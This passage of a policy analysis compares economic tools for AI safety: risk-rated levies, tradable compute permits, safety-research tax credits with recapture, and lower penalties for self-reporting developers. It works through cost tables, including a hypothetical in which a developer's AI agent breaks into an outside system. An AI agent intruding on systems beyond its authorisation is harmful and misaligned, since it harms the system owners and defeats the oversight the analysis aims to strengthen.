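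That test is easy to pass in theory, but nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety research or inspection removes, so Jones uses assumed values. A shortage of specialists also limits what a regulator can do with the money, since $1.2 billion would pay for 3,000 of them at $400,000 each and there may not be that many to hire. Jones's model also takes AI development as given, so it doesn't compare spending on safety with slowing development.

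### A rate that depends on the risk

A levy can encourage safety as well as raise money if safer developers pay less. American deposit insurance sets premiums this way. When a bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors from a fund that banks pay into. Until 1993 every bank paid the same rate. Premiums now depend on examiners' ratings and financial measures of risk, and a large bank pays between about 0.025% and 0.42% of its assets minus its equity each year.

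The FDIC can compare its ratings with later bank failures, because about 500 banks failed between 2008 and 2014. But from 1996 to 2006 more than 90% of banks paid no premiums, because the fund had reached its target and the law then barred the FDIC from charging well-rated banks. Most banks could therefore take somewhat more risk in the years before the 2008 crisis without paying a premium for it. An AI levy would need to charge riskier developers more even when the regulator had all the money it needed.

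Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue owes a levy of 1% of that revenue, or 0.25% if it gets the best audit rating. The best rating cuts the levy from $200 million to $50 million, saving the developer $150 million a year. In the table, the developer can get that rating by spending $100 million on real safety work or $10 million on paperwork that fools the auditor.

| $ million | No extra work | Real safety work | Paperwork |
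|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the work | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Levy | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 200 | 150 | 60 |

Even with the discount, paperwork costs the developer less than real safety work, though real work now costs less than doing nothing. The government could deter developers from doing only paperwork by having a second team repeat some of the auditor's tests. If the developer had a 30% chance of being caught, real work would be cheaper only if getting caught meant losing the discount and paying a penalty of more than $150 million. With SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, the chance of being caught would have to be about 60%. A discount this large also increases the pressure on the auditor, so the developer should not choose or pay them. With compulsory insurance, by contrast, the insurer would lose its own money if it rated the developer too generously.

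The value of the discount depends on the developer's revenue, but the danger its model poses may not. A developer with $500 million in revenue and an equally dangerous model would save less than $4 million by getting the best rating. The discount would also act as a subsidy if the developer spent the savings on the race with its competitors. In Jensen and colleagues' model, subsidising a developer that is much more careful than its competitors often makes the race safer, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can often do harm.

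Permits could replace the levy. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes a limit on the total compute for high-stakes training runs, with tradable permits. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier. If a run used 100 units of compute and permits cost $1 million each, a developer with a multiplier of 0.5 would pay $50 million for 50 permits, while one with a multiplier of 2 would pay $200 million for 200. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the scheme, and revenue from permit auctions could fund evaluators in countries that have none.

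Lenient ratings would weaken these permits more than they would weaken a levy. If the government issued 600 permits and every developer had a multiplier of 1, developers could use 600 units of compute. If evaluators gave every developer 0.5, the same permits would allow 1,200 units. To prevent this, the government would need to set a separate limit on unweighted compute, or reduce the number of permits as ratings improved.

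Christoph accepts that compute is not the same as harm, and that developers might split training runs to avoid the rules. He still concludes from carbon markets and bank regulation that imperfect pricing is better than none. Emissions covered by the EU's carbon market have fallen by about 47%, but officials can measure them directly. The bank levies support his conclusion less, because they did little to reduce total risk at the banks most likely to fail.

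### A tax credit that the government can take back

A government can also pay developers for safety work. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a tax credit for AI safety research, tax relief for customers who buy secure AI products, and a rule that reclaims tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public safety work. They argue that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe, and that a credit can make safety research profitable without penalising other research. A credit may therefore be easier to pass than a tax or a mandate.

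*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) compares the credit to the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave companies a tax credit for developing drugs for rare diseases. Hundreds of such drugs followed. Drug companies already had money, and the drug credit changed how they spent it. Arbel thinks AI companies need a similar incentive, and points out that OpenAI promised 20% of its compute to a safety team but gave it only 1% to 2%.

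Safety research is harder to define than orphan drugs. The American orphan drug law covers diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 people in the country. Officials can check whether a drug qualifies by counting patients, but they have no similar test for safety research.

An earlier proposal shows how much the cost of a tax credit depends on which spending counts. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) recommends a 25% credit. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reports that, to qualify, a company would have to spend more than it did the year before and publish its findings. Suppose a developer raised its safety spending from $100 million to $120 million. A credit on the whole amount would cost the government $30 million for $20 million of extra research, while a credit on the increase alone would cost $5 million.

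The requirement to spend more each year also rewards relabelling, because ordinary work that a developer newly calls safety research looks like an increase. The eight research areas that Americans for Responsible Innovation would cover include data privacy and AI governance, which many developers already work on to satisfy business customers and regulators. A developer that relabelled $200 million of this work would collect $50 million without doing anything new.

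Arbel calls relabelling the most serious objection to the credit. He replies that companies already have all the incentive they need to improve their models, so it would be irrational for them to risk their reputation by diverting a modest subsidy. But a developer that relabels its work can carry on as before and pay less tax, without diverting anything. Arbel and Eyal-Cohen also propose outside attestation and audits, which are a more convincing safeguard. Publication would also help, because other researchers could see what the government had paid for.

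The government could also use the credit to enforce governance duties, by taking it back (known as "recapture") from developers that break them. Owners who claim America's low-income housing credit may already have to repay part of it if a building stops meeting the rules within 15 years. An AI developer that had claimed $50 million a year for five years could lose $250 million by releasing a model without a required test, far more than SB 53's maximum fine. But recapture would not deter a developer that never claimed the credit, and that may be the developer that does the least safety work.

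A levy could fix that if every frontier developer owed it and could subtract the credit from it. A developer that did no safety research would then pay the full amount, and the credit would be worth something even to a developer with no taxable profit. As with Sweden's refunded charge, the money could stay within the industry but move from less careful companies to more careful ones.

Tax relief for customers would give foreign developers a reason to meet the American standard, since their customers would get the relief only if they did. Arbel suggests, for example, a 10% credit on each token from a certified service, so a business that spent $1 million would save $100,000. The relief would not affect a model that a developer used only internally.

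### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

Both the discount and the credit reward good conduct that an auditor can see. But often only the developer knows about a failure, and an ordinary penalty can discourage it from looking for failures. The legal scholars Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman analysed this problem in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). A company that monitors its staff prevents some offences, but it also creates evidence of those it fails to prevent. If the penalty is the same whether or not the company monitors, monitoring can increase what it expects to pay.

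Suppose a developer faces a $100 million penalty if one of its AI agents breaks into an outside system. Without monitoring, there is a 20% chance of a break-in, and the regulator would learn of 10% of break-ins. Monitoring halves the chance of a break-in but leaves records and witnesses, so the regulator would learn of 60% of break-ins even if the developer didn't report them.

| | Doesn't monitor | Monitors and keeps quiet | Monitors and reports |
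|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a break-in | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the regulator learns of it | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| Expected payment with a fixed $100 million penalty | $2 million | $6 million | $10 million |
| Expected payment if reporting cuts the penalty to $15 million | $2 million | $6 million | $1.5 million |

With a fixed penalty, the developer's cheapest choice is not to monitor, although monitoring would prevent half the break-ins. The reduced penalty makes monitoring and reporting the cheapest choice, as long as monitoring costs less than $500,000. If monitoring cost $3 million, the government could raise the full penalty to $300 million and leave the reduced one at $15 million. A developer that didn't monitor would then expect to pay $6 million, compared with $4.5 million for one that monitored and reported.

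Arlen and Kraakman would keep some penalty even for a company that does everything asked of it, so that it still has a reason to prevent offences. Similarly, the US Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly, but the agency can still recover what the company gained by breaking the rule. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that reported themselves to the agency went on to comply better and pollute less. Companies that report themselves may already be unusually careful, so the policy may not be the only cause.

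For AI, the regulator would have to decide what counts as adequate monitoring, or developers could earn the reduction with a compliance programme that they documented but barely carried out. A report might also help victims sue, and a developer that expected billions of dollars in claims would not report itself to save $85 million. The full penalty also has to be large enough for a reduction to matter, and under SB 53 a developer that reported itself could save at most $1 million per violation.
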